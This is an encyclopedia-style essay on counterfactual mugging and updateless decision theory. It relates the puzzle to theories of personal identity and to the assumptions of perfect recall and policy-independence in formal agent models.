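# Closed individualism and personal identity over time in decision-theoretic paradoxes

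## Counterfactual mugging and the conflict it creates

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory in which the plan that looks best before a coin toss requires an act that looks pointless once the coin has landed. Philosophers and AI researchers use the case to ask how much a person should let new information change what she does, and whether she still has any reason to follow a good plan when she can now only lose by doing so.

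An honest predictor, very good at foreseeing what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor explains the arrangement to the agent and asks her for $10, which she is free to refuse. If it lands tails, the predictor pays her $1,000,000 if it predicted that she would hand over the $10 on heads, and nothing otherwise. The problem is whether she should pay once the coin has landed heads.

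Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem under this name in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. His version has different sums and the sides of the coin swapped, so the predictor, "Omega", asks for $100 on tails and would have paid $10,000 on heads. The larger gap between price and prize comes from a later version by Jessica Taylor, in *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*. Nesov specified that the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, that she will never meet Omega again, and that her choice will change nothing else in the world. In a postscript he also asked readers to treat the coin as deterministic, so that even if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, the coin falls the same way in nearly all of them. The agent therefore cannot pay to earn a reputation or to enrich a real counterpart in a parallel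 world.

### The sums before and after the toss

Decision theorists usually compare options by their expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Dollars can stand in for utility here. A million dollars may not be worth exactly 100,000 times as much to someone as ten dollars, but the amounts are far enough apart that this doesn't change which option is better.

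Before the toss, the agent can choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for every observation she might face. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this an observation-to-action mapping. The only observation that requires an action is the request that follows heads, so she has two policies to compare. Judging them ex ante means judging them from before the toss, when heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5.

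| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$10 | +$1,000,000 | $499,995 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The top figure in the last column is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10. The same calculation with Nesov's amounts gives $4,950. Once the agent sees heads, she no longer counts the tails column. Paying is now worth −$10 and refusing $0, so the ranking is reversed.

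The policy of paying has the higher expected value even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Suppose it is right with probability *q* about both payers and refusers. Paying is then worth 0.5 × *q* × $1,000,000 − $5, and refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000, because the predictor will sometimes mistake a refuser for a payer. Paying is worth more whenever *q* is above 0.500005.

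An agent is dynamically consistent if the action that looks best when the time comes is the one called for by the plan that was best ex ante. The agent in this case is not. Someone who sets out for a shop and turns back on hearing that it has closed is consistent, because any sensible plan would have included going home if the shop was closed. The agent facing the predictor had a plan that told her to pay on heads. She has since learned only that the coin landed heads, yet paying no longer looks best to her.

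Most decisions never produce this split, and the algebra shows why. In an ordinary gamble the value of a policy is a sum with one part for each observation:

value = 0.5 × (payoff on heads, given the act on heads) + 0.5 × (payoff on tails, given the act on tails)

Each part depends on its own act alone. The agent can wait, see which way the coin fell, pick the best act for that side, and end up with the best policy overall. In counterfactual mugging the second part is different:

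value = 0.5 × (payoff on heads, given the act on heads) + 0.5 × (payoff on tails, given the predicted act *on heads*)

Because of the prediction, the agent's act on heads now appears in both parts. An agent who waits for heads and then considers only the first part saves $10 there and gives up $1,000,000 in the second.

### What the standard theories recommend

The two best-known theories of rational choice both use expected utility but calculate it differently. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it causes, while one following evidential decision theory (EDT) judges it by the outcomes she should expect given that she takes it. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the CDT choice as the act *a* with the highest E(U(*a*)), the expected utility if something outside the agent set her act to *a*. The EDT choice is the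 *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), the expected utility in cases where the agent does *a*. His running example is a genetic lesion that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Even if smoking itself is harmless, smokers will have more cancer than others. On the usual reading, this gives a follower of EDT a reason not to smoke but gives a follower of CDT no such reason.

In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay. After heads, paying causes only a $10 loss, so the follower of CDT keeps her money. For a follower of EDT, paying would also be good evidence that the predictor took her for a payer, but that prediction affects her winnings only on tails, and she knows that the coin fell heads. She therefore expects to lose $10 if she pays. *Counterfactual mugging*, an entry in the LessWrong Wiki, accordingly gives refusal as the answer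 for both theories.

Before the toss, followers of CDT and EDT would both want to commit to paying. The follower of CDT would need to commit before the predictor examines her, because a later commitment couldn't cause a favourable prediction. The disagreement over counterfactual mugging therefore concerns how the agent should respond to learning that the coin fell heads, and has little to do with the difference between causal and evidential reasoning.

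An updateless agent follows the policy that is best ex ante, whatever she has since observed. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory of this kind in 2009, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe it as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to. Such an agent pays the $10. She uses the observation that the coin fell heads to tell which part of her policy applies, but she does not re-rank the policies because of it.

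*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) states that an agent must make two changes to act as she would ideally have bound herself to act. She must evaluate policies instead of single acts, and she must stop conditioning on her observations. An agent who makes only the first change still takes heads as given when she compares "pay if asked" with "refuse if asked". She compares −$10 with $0 in the heads column of the table and refuses. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for a case in which an agent who makes only the first change acts differently from one who makes both. Abram Demski answered with counterfactual mugging.

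### Paying and refusing

The argument for paying starts from the agent's own judgement. If asked before the coin toss, she would say that "pay if asked" is the better policy by almost half a million dollars. Her values have not changed since then, and nothing about the arrangement has turned out differently from what she would have supposed. If she drops the policy in the one case where it costs her money, she never had it, and a good predictor would have known that. People who refuse collect nothing from such games, while people who pay collect $499,995 on average. An early commenter under Nesov's post imagined the coin landing the other way and the predictor saying that it would have paid out had it not foreseen a refusal. Anyone told this would wish to have been the sort of person who pays.

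A symmetrical version of the problem removes the element of luck. The predictor asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $1,000,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who would pay in both cases ends up with $999,990 either way. An agent who pays only when the payment itself benefits her ends up with $0 either way, so her policy does not seem to gain her anything.

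A refuser can accept all of that arithmetic and still keep her $10. The coin has already landed, so if she pays, she is poorer and nobody is richer. Committing last week to pay would have been worthwhile, but she had never heard of the game, and she sees no reason to act as though she had committed. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) questions where the payer gets the 0.5s in her calculation. They were the right probabilities before the toss, but for a person looking at heads, the probability of heads is 1.

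She can also point to a difference from Newcomb's problem, the older puzzle about a predictor. There the agent may take a closed box alone or together with a second box holding $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the second box. People who leave the $1,000 end up rich, but nobody who hands over the $10 in counterfactual mugging gets anything in return. The ex ante calculation also supports paying any amount below $1,000,000. At $900,000 the policy still has an expected value of $50,000, so by this reasoning the payer should ruin herself after heads for a prize she already knows she will not get. Nesov's commenters raised the demand from $100 to the murder of fifteen people, and at least one of them accepted, though perhaps not seriously.

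A further question is how early "before" is. Another commenter imagined a second predictor, "No-mega", who asks for nothing and rewards people who would have refused to pay the first. If either predictor's prize is $1,000,000 and the agent will meet one or the other, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second is below about one in three. The payer can reply that she has met the first predictor and so can ignore the second, but this relies on something she has observed, and a refuser can ask why she may take the predictor as given but not the coin. She can also answer that the second predictor was never very likely. That may be true and is enough for this case, but it doesn't settle which observations she should set aside in general. In the MIRI/OP exchange, Demski called the choice of starting point a basic problem for updateless decision theory.

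### Whose gain and whose loss

Both sides of the debate accept that an agent who can bind herself in advance should do so, and Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) treats this as common ground. Nesov's example was a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if she withholds the $100. Under that contract, paying costs her less than refusing even after the coin has landed against her, so CDT and EDT both recommend it. The dispute is about an agent who has made no contract or earlier resolution to pay, and who first meets the problem when the predictor asks for the money.

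In a second essay, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), Schmied argues that for such an agent, the advice to act as if bound makes sense only alongside a claim about what exists. He considers a related case in which a predictor blackmails only people it expects to pay. He thinks that to refuse after the threat has arrived, the agent must suppose that other branches of reality exist and she can improve them, that her choice can make her present situation never have happened, or that she might be an abstract computation on which the real world depends. Not everyone agrees that the advice needs such support. Still, each of these claims bears on what the agent is or where she exists, which arithmetic cannot settle.

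The figure of $499,995 already depends on a similar assumption, because it combines a gain on tails with a loss on heads as though both belonged to one person. Yet no one in the story both pays the $10 and receives the $1,000,000. Before the toss this hardly matters, since one person faces both prospects and it seems natural for her to add them up. After heads, the woman holding the $10 can fairly ask whether the person who would have won on tails is herself, in any sense that gives her a reason to pay.

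Closed individualism is the common view that each person is a separate subject who stays numerically the same over time. Taylor suspects that the two judgements conflict because an assumption of this kind is built into the formal picture of an agent. Which assumption about who "you" are does the problem rely on, and would the conflict remain under a different one?

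## Closed individualism and its rivals

The term "closed individualism" comes from Daniel Kolak's *I Am You* (2004), which defends the claim that we are all the same person. Kolak calls the common view "closed" because it holds that a person's identity stops at the borders by which people ordinarily tell one another apart, such as skin, place and memory. He thinks this view is incoherent and that anyone who gives it up can accept either empty individualism, on which no person exists continuously over time in the ordinary sense, or open individualism, on which there is a single person who is everyone.

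### Borders and boundaries

Much of Kolak's argument rests on a distinction between borders and boundaries. A border is any real difference between people, or between periods of one life, and a boundary is a border where one person ends and another begins. A forty-year-old woman has a different body, memories and address than she had as a girl, but a closed individualist counts none of these differences as a boundary. Kolak asks why differences of the same sort should count as boundaries when they fall between two people alive at the same time.

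The opening chapter, *Personal Borders* (2004), says that there is one person in the world, and that this denies only the significance of the borders between people. A later chapter, *Identity borders* (2004), lists eight such borders, including differences of body, place, psychology, causal history and soul, and concludes that none has to be a boundary between persons. That shows at most that open individualism is possible. Catterson (2008), in *Changing the subject*, argues that even if philosophers have no necessary and sufficient conditions for telling one person from another, it doesn't follow that there is only one. Arnold Zuboff has instead used probability to argue for a single subject.

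In *Awareness Monism (9/11)*, a blog version of a master's thesis, Edralis finds four assumptions behind the closed view in Kolak's book and compares how they fare under the other two views.

| Assumption | Closed | Empty | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a single individual, continuous in space and time | Yes | No | No |
| You survive only if someone later is identical to you, and this is what matters in survival | Yes | No | Yes |
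| Whether a later individual is you depends on that individual alone, whoever else exists | Yes | No | Yes |
| Definite boundaries separate one person from another | Yes | Weakly | No |

Open individualists share the ordinary view that you survive only if someone later is you, but they think this condition is very easy to meet. According to Edralis, Kolak for this reason regards his own view, open individualism, as the more conservative of the two rivals to closed individualism.

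Kolak treats closed individualism as common sense. He places the Buddha, David Hume and, most recently, Derek Parfit under empty individualism. In *Psychological borders*, Kolak (2004) adds Robert Nozick and Sydney Shoemaker. The forerunners he names for open individualism are the Upanishads, Averroës, Giordano Bruno, Josiah Royce, the physicists Erwin Schrödinger and Freeman Dyson, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle.

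Andrés Gómez-Emilsson gives a shorter test in *Ontological Qualia* (2015), a post on his blog Qualia Computing. A view is closed individualism if it holds that there is at most one instance of you at any given time and that you continue to exist from moment to moment. How long you last makes no difference, so someone who expects to go to heaven and someone who thinks death is the end are both closed individualists. Empty individualists deny that you continue to exist from moment to moment. Open individualists think you are present wherever anyone is conscious, so they reject the limit of one instance.

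These conditions are useful, but they don't cover every case. If a machine copied a woman and both of the resulting people were her, there would be two instances of her at once, but it wouldn't follow that she was also her neighbour. Rejecting "at most one instance" is therefore only part of open individualism. Gómez-Emilsson also defines empty individualism more strictly than Kolak does. For Gómez-Emilsson, you exist only as a time-slice, a person as they are at one moment, whether or not other moments are equally real. Kolak denies only that persons persist in the ordinary sense, and this difference affects whether Parfit belongs where both of them put him.

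### Being one person and being alike

Numerical identity is the relation that matters for counting persons. If the girl in an old photograph is numerically identical to the woman holding it, they are one person, however little they resemble each other. When people say that a friend is "not the same person" after a bad accident, they mean that her character has changed, and they assume that she still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns against confusing this sense of "same person" with the question of whether she still exists. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, likewise separates counting persons from judging how alike they are.

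Two people can also be exactly alike without being the same person. Eric Olson, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, imagines a machine that scans whoever steps into one box and builds an exact duplicate in another. Two people wake up with the same apparent memories, and each is convinced that she is the one who stepped in.

Numerical identity has no degrees, and one thing can't be identical to two different things. It is also transitive, so if *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. Resemblance and memory have none of these properties.

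### What keeps a person in existence

Closed individualists agree that people persist over time but disagree about what makes them persist. The oldest answer is the soul. In the *Phaedo*, Plato held that each person is essentially a simple, immaterial soul and so can outlive the body. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Butler and Thomas Reid also held that a person remains the same substance over time, and that memory can reveal this sameness but cannot create it.

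Others say that we persist as bodies or as living organisms. Animalists, who say each of us is a human animal, can easily explain how you were once a foetus and how you could end up in a permanent vegetative state. They have more trouble with brain transplants. If a surgeon put your brain into someone else's head, the recipient would have your memories and plans, and most people feel that she would be you. Animalists have to say that you stayed behind without a brain while someone else received a new organ. They generally admit that this sounds wrong, but reply that other theories have worse problems, such as explaining why the animal sitting in your chair isn't also thinking your thoughts.

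Most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have preferred some form of psychological continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) traces these views to John Locke, who held that you are whichever past person your consciousness reaches back to. Readers usually take this to mean the person whose experiences you remember. Reid objected with the example of a general who remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer. The officer remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general no longer does. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This violates the transitivity of identity.

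Later psychological theorists repaired the account with chains of overlapping memories, which link the general to the boy through the officer. They also counted intentions, beliefs and character traits as links. Butler had objected that remembering an experience already presupposes that it was yours. Shoemaker and Parfit answered him with "quasi-memory", which has the right sort of causal connection to an experience that someone had, whether or not that was the person remembering it.

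### One person becomes two

Once psychological continuity no longer presupposes identity, one person can be psychologically continuous with two others at once. The standard example starts from a real operation. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, and people survive with the other. Suppose a surgeon could also move the remaining hemisphere into a different, empty head. The recipient would wake with the patient's memories and character, and on any psychological account she would be the patient.

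Now the surgeon saves both halves and puts each into a different empty head. In "My Division", Parfit's version, the halves go into the bodies of his two brothers, as Suikkanen describes in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*. Philosophers call the resulting people Lefty and Righty. Each has the same claim to be the original that a sole survivor would have had. If that claim is good enough, it follows that

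original = Lefty, and original = Righty, so Lefty = Righty.

But Lefty and Righty are two people. They wake in different beds, and one can catch a cold while the other stays well.

The original might have become one of the two, both of them, or neither. The two have equal claims to be her, so choosing just one looks arbitrary. A believer in souls could insist that her soul went to Lefty, but nothing else about Lefty would support this. If she became both, one person now has two bodies and two separate streams of consciousness, which Parfit thought greatly distorted the concept of a person.

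Many psychological theorists answer "neither" and adopt a non-branching rule, under which a later person is you only if she is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else then is. This rule removes the contradiction, but it implies that division kills the patient. If the right half of the brain dies on the way to theatre, Lefty is the original patient. Lefty has the same half-brain and the same memories when both transplants succeed, yet the original patient is then dead because the other half also survived. A patient who wanted to go on existing should therefore want the surgeon to destroy one half, but most people, if they had to choose, would rather have both halves saved.

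Animalists can say that only an organ divides here, since the patient stays on the table. This answers the example but perhaps not the general problem. In *All the World's a Stage*, Sider points out that a formally similar difficulty arises for bodily continuity, or any other relation that is supposed to matter in survival, if that relation can branch.

### Relation R in place of identity

Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. He starts from reductionism, the view that a person's identity over time consists in more particular facts, which we can describe without assuming that the same person is present throughout. In his preferred version, those facts are psychological. Two stages of a life are connected when there are direct links between them, such as memory, intention or belief. They are strongly connected if there are at least half as many links as hold over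 any day in almost everyone's life. They are continuous if overlapping chains of strong connections lead from one to the other. Relation R is connectedness and continuity together.

Parfit also argued against souls with his "Combined Spectrum", a series of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of your cells with copies of Greta Garbo's, until the person who wakes up is exactly like Garbo in body and mind. If a soul or some other all-or-nothing fact settles who wakes up, then somewhere in the series a few cells must make the difference between your life and your death. Parfit found this absurd. Reductionists can say that the early patients are you and the late ones are not. In the middle cases, once we know how the cells and memories are distributed, there is nothing more to find out about whether the patient is you. Suikkanen notes a reply from Roy Sorensen, who thinks that vague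 concepts have sharp limits that we can't discover. On that view, an unknown line in the series is no stranger than an unknown line between a heap and a few grains.

In Parfit's argument from division, the original has relation R to Lefty just as fully as she would to a sole survivor. A sole survivor would give her everything that matters in ordinary survival, and the existence of a second survivor can hardly take that away. So division preserves what matters, but it doesn't preserve identity, because she can't be both people. What matters must therefore be something other than identity, and relation R is the obvious candidate, since it can hold between one person and two. Even a thoroughly selfish patient would have reason to care what happens to Lefty and Righty.

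Kolak also starts from fission and agrees that it preserves what matters. But he is sure that identity is what matters, so he concludes that one person can be in two places and that identity survives fission, a claim he repeats in *Room for a view* (Kolak 2008). To argue that identity does not depend on psychology, he imagines a virus that gradually wipes out his memories and personality, builds new ones, and then causes terrible pain. Kolak says he would fear the pain as his own, even though little or nothing of relation R would be left by then. Many people share that fear. But Parfit could attribute it to the belief in a deeper fact that his Spectrum argument attacks, so the example will mostly persuade those who already hold that belief.

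### Lewis's overlapping persons

David Lewis tried to avoid choosing between psychological continuity and identity as what matters in survival. NYU's *Lewis* (2001), a lecture handout, records that he accepted both. He could do so because he took a person to be extended in time, with earlier and later stages as parts. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, quotes Lewis's definition of a person as a "maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages". This means that all the stages bear relation R to one another, and no further stage could be added without breaking that condition.

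A single run of stages leads up to the division, and Lefty's and Righty's separate stages follow it. Lefty's later stages don't bear relation R to Righty's, so no single collection can include them all. Instead, two maximal collections each contain the shared early stages and one of the later branches. By Lewis's definition, there were two people all along, like two roads that run together for some miles and then fork. Neither person dies in the operation and no one becomes two people, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

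Gabriel Uzquiano explains in his notes on *Survival and Identity* why Lewis saw no rivalry between relation R and identity. Relation R holds between stages, whereas identity holds between whole persons. Two stages belong to some one person exactly when relation R holds between them, so anyone who cares about one relation already cares about the other.

On Lewis's account, how many people are in the room before the operation depends, oddly, on what the surgeon does afterwards, and if there are two, they cannot tell. The account is also less comforting if Righty dies the next morning and Lefty lives for decades. Their wish to survive, before the operation, was a single thought in a single shared stage. By Lewis's definitions Righty got what he wished for, because the shared stage bears relation R to stages decades later, even though those stages belong to Lefty and not to him. Lewis keeps the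 principle that identity matters, but here it does not guarantee that the person who wanted to live will.

His persons still pass Gómez-Emilsson's test, because each continues from moment to moment with one instance at a time. But they are less separate than closed individualists usually take persons to be, because they share every thought and act until the operation.

### Does Parfit believe in persisting persons?

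Kolak and Gómez-Emilsson both count Parfit as an empty individualist, but his own account of his position fits that label badly. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) compares the identity of persons with that of ships and nations. A nation lasts as long as there is enough continuity of population, territory, culture and politics, and once we know about those, there is nothing more to find out. Nobody concludes from this that nations exist for only an instant. Parfit also says that his view in no way questions the claim that all of his future is equally *his* future, and he denies that his phrase "a person at a time" introduces a new kind of entity.

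Parfit rejects a "further fact" of identity beyond physical and psychological continuity, and he thinks most people believe in such a fact, or would if asked. Kolak can therefore defend calling him an empty individualist, because Kolak says only that empty individualists deny persisting persons as people ordinarily understand them. He groups Parfit, Nozick and Shoemaker together because all three deny that someone survives only if a later individual is identical to her. Yet Shoemaker and Nozick both set out conditions under which a person continues to exist, which would be strange if they thought that nobody does.

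According to Suikkanen, Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that reductionism leads to a partial disintegration of persons, and that we should often think in terms of short-lived "selves". This is some evidence against closed individualism, but it is advice about which units to care about. One can hold that the parts of a life matter separately and still belong to one life.

Locke said only that a relation between earlier and later stages makes them stages of one person, which it can do even if the stages are different. In 1736 Butler misread him in a similar way, complaining that on Locke's account today's self is not really the same as yesterday's, but another that has replaced it.

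Parfit's reductionism is therefore better kept apart from empty individualism, understood as the view that no subject persists. In counterfactual mugging, a reductionist can agree that the woman who has just seen heads is the same person who, before the toss, would have wanted herself to pay, but may doubt that this matters very much. An empty individualist has to say that the woman before the toss and the woman after it are different subjects.

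### The chooser and the beneficiary

The question "Who is she?" can be about the person deciding or the person she is deciding for. The encyclopedia entry on personal identity has an example that distinguishes the two questions. Surgeons are about to put your brain into my head, and neither of us can stop them. The resulting person will be in terrible pain unless one of us pays a large sum beforehand. If we are both entirely selfish, which of us has a reason to pay?

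Each of us would clearly be deciding about our own money. The dispute is over who will feel the pain. On a psychological account it will be you, so you should pay. An animalist will say it will be me with a new brain, so I should pay. Someone who accepts Parfit's conclusion may think you have a reason to pay even if the person in pain won't be you.

The *chooser* is whatever makes the decision, which might be a person, a time-slice, a set of copies or a policy. The *beneficiary* is anyone whose gains and losses the chooser counts when comparing options. A woman who saves for her old age is both, at least on the closed view, so the difference is easy to overlook. A trustee who invests money for a child is only the chooser. Knowing who fills one role doesn't tell us who fills the other, since a momentary chooser could care about a whole life, and a person who lives to ninety could care only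 about this afternoon. Parfit argued that it need not be irrational to care less about the parts of one's future to which one is less closely connected.

When a person divides, these views describe the same choice differently. Suppose that before the operation the patient can pay $10 to prevent a painful recovery for Lefty, one of the two people who wake up afterwards. Under the non-branching rule, she will be dead by then, so she would be paying to help someone else. Parfit would say that she has as good a reason to pay as any patient has to make her own recovery less painful. On Lewis's view, two people pay together but only one of them benefits, and neither can know which. An open individualist would say that she is paying for her own comfort, as she would be if she paid for anyone else's.

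Counting well-being by time-slices instead of persons does not automatically change which decision is best. Suikkanen describes two ways of adding up well-being, which he takes from the philosopher John Broome. One can total each person's life and then add the lives together, or total everyone's well-being at each moment and then add the moments together. Both methods give the same answer as long as each stage belongs to exactly one life. Lewis's overlapping persons violate that condition because they share stages. Suppose the patient enjoys 10 units of well-being before the division, and afterwards Lefty enjoys 4 and Righty 6. Adding by moments gives 20, but adding by lives gives 14 plus 16, or 30, because both lives include the first 10. Time-slices also make a different kind of difference when a chooser counts only some of them.

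In counterfactual mugging, a woman who has seen the coin land heads must decide whether to hand over $10. If she counts only what happens to her from now on, she keeps it. If she also counts what she would have received on tails, she pays. Soul, organism and psychological-continuity accounts of identity all specify which people at *other times* are her. But the winner of the $1,000,000 exists in a different outcome of the toss, so a closed individualist who is certain of having been the same person since birth may still not know whether to take the winner into account.

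## What a single linear lifetime assumes

Formal models of choice rarely mention persons. Economists and AI researchers describe an agent by what it observes, remembers and does, and they leave aside whether a soul, an organism or a chain of memories unites its life. Their standard model still assumes that this life runs in a single line from start to finish, and that at each point the agent knows everything that has happened to it so far. In a world that fits this model, a plan that was best at the outset remains best as it unfolds. Counterfactual mugging doesn't fit, though which assumption fails depends on how one describes the prediction.

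### The agent as a rule for acting

At each step the agent receives an observation, adds it to its history and acts. If *o* stands for an observation and *a* for an action, the agent's history just before its third action is

*h* = *o*₁ *a*₁ *o*₂ *a*₂ *o*₃

and its policy π gives the next action, *a*₃ = π(*h*). A policy has an answer for every history the agent might face, including the many it will never meet. For a chess program, that means a reply to every sequence of moves an opponent could make.

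Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a version of the model in which the agent acts and then receives a "percept", an observation that brings some amount of utility. Their agent lives for a fixed number of steps and tries to maximize its total utility over those steps. They call the usual form of the model "dualistic" because it keeps agent and environment apart. The agent can affect the environment only by acting, and the environment contains no information about the agent beyond its past actions. This separation holds for a program that plays chess or Go, but not for one whose opponents can read its source code.

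The model puts every observation into one chooser's history and adds up every gain as though one beneficiary received them all, although it includes no claim that a subject persists from step to step.

### Four separate assumptions

A linear lifetime of this kind involves four assumptions, which are easy to run together.

| Assumption | What it requires | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | Only one thing at a time is acting on the policy | A machine duplicates a woman, and both of them go on living |
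| Unbranching order | Each moment of the agent's life has at most one next moment | Engineers rebuild a dead woman from the same scan twice, a century apart |
| Full memory | The agent remembers every earlier observation and action | A drug wipes out yesterday |
| Response to performed actions only | What happens next may depend on what the agent has done, but not on what it would have done | A predictor rewards people for what they would have done |

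Closed individualism supplies the assumptions "one instance" and "unbranching order", which are close to the two conditions in Gómez-Emilsson's test. They usually hold or fail together, but either can fail alone. The woman rebuilt twice from one scan is never in two places at once, yet her life forks at the scan. A time traveller who visits her younger self is in two places at once, but her experiences still form a single line. Most closed individualists would count the time traveller as one person, so the formal model is a little stricter than the philosophical view.

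Full memory is an additional assumption, because someone can remain the same person despite amnesia. Animalists and believers in souls can readily accept this, and psychological theorists can usually find other links across the gap, such as character or intentions. Only Locke's original memory test, which later writers revised, implies that a different person lived through the forgotten period.

Game theorists call full memory "perfect recall". In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) define a decision maker as having perfect recall if, whenever she can't tell two situations apart, the same sequence of earlier choices and information leads to both. Battigalli (1997) observes that game theorists regard this as an assumption about rationality. They don't treat it as a condition for being one agent.

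Piccione and Rubinstein also mention John Isbell's older interpretation, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation. Its staff have the same interests but act on different occasions, and they follow instructions that management has kept simple. The formal problem is the same whether one person forgets something or several people never knew it, so it doesn't determine how many people are involved.

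Closed individualism also leaves open how other people respond to a person's character. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a single car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are and treat it the same every day. Once many such cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, drivers start to cut them off. The car's journey then depends on its known policy as well as on what it does at each junction. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, excludes this dependence on policy. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*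 (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) deliberately allows it, using environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

### Why a good plan stays good

When all four assumptions hold, the agent is dynamically consistent. Piccione and Rubinstein call it well known that, with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. A strategy is time consistent if the agent, once it has started, never prefers to continue differently. A simplified reconstruction of the argument starts by splitting a policy by the first observation.

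Let P(*o*) be the probability that the first observation is *o*. Let π*ₒ* be the part of the policy that covers every history beginning with *o*, and let V(π*ₒ* | *o*) be the utility the agent can expect from that part once it has observed *o*. The policy's expected utility is then a sum over the possible first observations:

EU(π) = Σ*ₒ* P(*o*) × V(π*ₒ* | *o*)

Because there is one instance living one unbranching life, every possible life has exactly one first observation, and all its utility is counted under that observation. The agent remembers everything, so it can tell apart histories with different beginnings and choose each part of the policy separately. Because the environment responds only to actions the agent performs, the agent's plans don't change P(*o*), and what happens after *o* doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after some other observation.

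Suppose a policy is best ex ante, but after some observation *o* with positive probability, a different continuation would have expected utility higher by *d*. The agent could have included that continuation in the policy from the start and changed nothing else, which would have raised the policy's overall expected utility by P(*o*) × *d*. This contradicts the assumption that the policy was best, so the best policy ex ante is also best after every observation with positive probability. The same argument applies to the second observation, with the first now part of the remembered history, and so on to the end of the agent's life.

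Assuming a single linear lifetime also makes planning much easier. An agent with two available actions after each of ten possible observations has 1,024 policies, but it can find the best one with ten comparisons. Paul Christiano summarized the argument in a comment on *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2015 LessWrong post by IAFF-User-111. What an agent does after observing something affects only what happens after that observation, so it doesn't matter whether the agent updates. He named two possible exceptions, forgetting and correlations between policy and environment that don't arise through the agent's actions. IAFF-User-111 replied that the post's model could contain such correlations, and Christiano agreed.

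The argument also assumes that the agent wants the same things throughout and updates its probabilities in the ordinary way. Everitt and colleagues note that a fixed lifetime gives time consistency but a sliding horizon does not. Suppose a woman always cares only about today and tomorrow. On Monday she plans to spend $10 on Tuesday, even though it would grow to $30 by Wednesday if she saved it. On Tuesday she cares about Wednesday as well, so she saves the money. She still has a single linear life and perfect memory, but the part of her life she acts to benefit has changed.

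A persisting chooser, however, matters less than one might expect. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a way to divide a decision maker into separate "selves", one for each point of decision, who all have the same payoff. Each self does the best she can, given her beliefs and what the others will do. With perfect recall, their equilibrium behaviour leads to the same outcomes as one person's optimal plans. An empty individualist, who thinks that a new subject acts at every step, can therefore recommend the same actions as a closed individualist in any ordinary problem, provided all those subjects count the same gains and losses.

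### When memory fails

Forgetting can make the argument fail even without a predictor or copying machine. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the decision maker learns the result of a chance event and later forgets it. In a version with made-up amounts, a woman sees a fair coin land and can stop and collect $2. If she carries on, she forgets the result and has to name it. She wins $3 for correctly saying "heads" and $4 for correctly saying "tails", and she loses $2 for a wrong answer.

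Her best plan is to stop on heads, carry on after tails and then say "tails", which is worth $3 on average. But when she sees heads, she would rather carry on and say "heads", for $3 instead of $2. She can't plan for heads and tails separately, because her later answer must be the same in both cases. If she does carry on after heads, her later self will remember only the plan, say "tails" and lose $2. Piccione and Rubinstein find a related conflict in their better-known case of an absent-minded driver who can't tell one motorway exit from the next.

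### What the predictor changes

The woman in counterfactual mugging forgets nothing, and on the usual telling there is only one of her. Her policy is just her answer to heads, but because of the prediction, that answer also affects her payoff on tails. Suppose her policy is to pay, but after seeing heads she switches to refusing. She gains $10 on heads, so by the earlier argument the expected value of her policy should rise by 0.5 × $10, or $5. Instead, it drops from $499,995 to $0. The argument assumed that she could change the heads part of the sum without changing the tails part, and the prediction rules that out. Of the four assumptions, only "response to performed actions only" has failed.

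Bell and colleagues study this kind of failure in what they call Newcomblike decision processes, where rewards and later situations can depend directly on the agent's policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes only the closed box with probability *p* finds 10 units in it with probability *p*, and otherwise finds nothing. Taking the second box as well always adds 5 units, so for any fixed policy, taking both boxes brings the higher reward. But the policy's expected reward is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when the agent always leaves the second box.

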